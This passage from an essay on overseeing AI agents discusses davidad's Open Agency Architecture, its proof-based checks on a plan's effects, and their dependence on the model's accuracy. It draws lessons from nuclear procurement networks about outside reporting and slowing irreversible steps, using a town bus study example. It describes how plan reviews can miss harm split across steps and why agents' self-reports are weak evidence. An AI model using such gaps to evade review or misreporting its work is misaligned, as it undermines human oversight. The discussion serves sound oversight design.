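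davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), proposed a more ambitious check. Humans and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the world, and software would use it to prove that a plan's overall effects stayed within limits that the humans had set. It would then matter little how the planner had divided the steps. But the proof would only be as good as the model and the limits. A model of the bus study that left out what colleagues know about one another would not predict that they could find each other's journeys. One reader called the proposal far too ambitious, and davidad has since replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

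Nuclear procurement gives another reason for caution, because intelligence agencies and inspectors exposed most of the large networks after many of the parts had already passed through. A plan reviewer may also need information from sources other than the planner and its agents. Residents might complain about the bus study, another town using the same planner might report a problem, or a statistician who receives the joined file might notice that it identifies people. Drexler's overseeing systems could collect such reports, but the systems will be less useful if they rely on the agents' own accounts of their work.

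Outside information also takes time to arrive. Officials discovered Pakistan's centrifuge programme years before it could supply a weapon, but an AI agent might finish the whole bus plan in an afternoon. The town can slow down the steps it could not undo and let the others go ahead. For example, it can return a passenger counter, but after sending the joined file to another organisation, it cannot be sure of getting every copy back.
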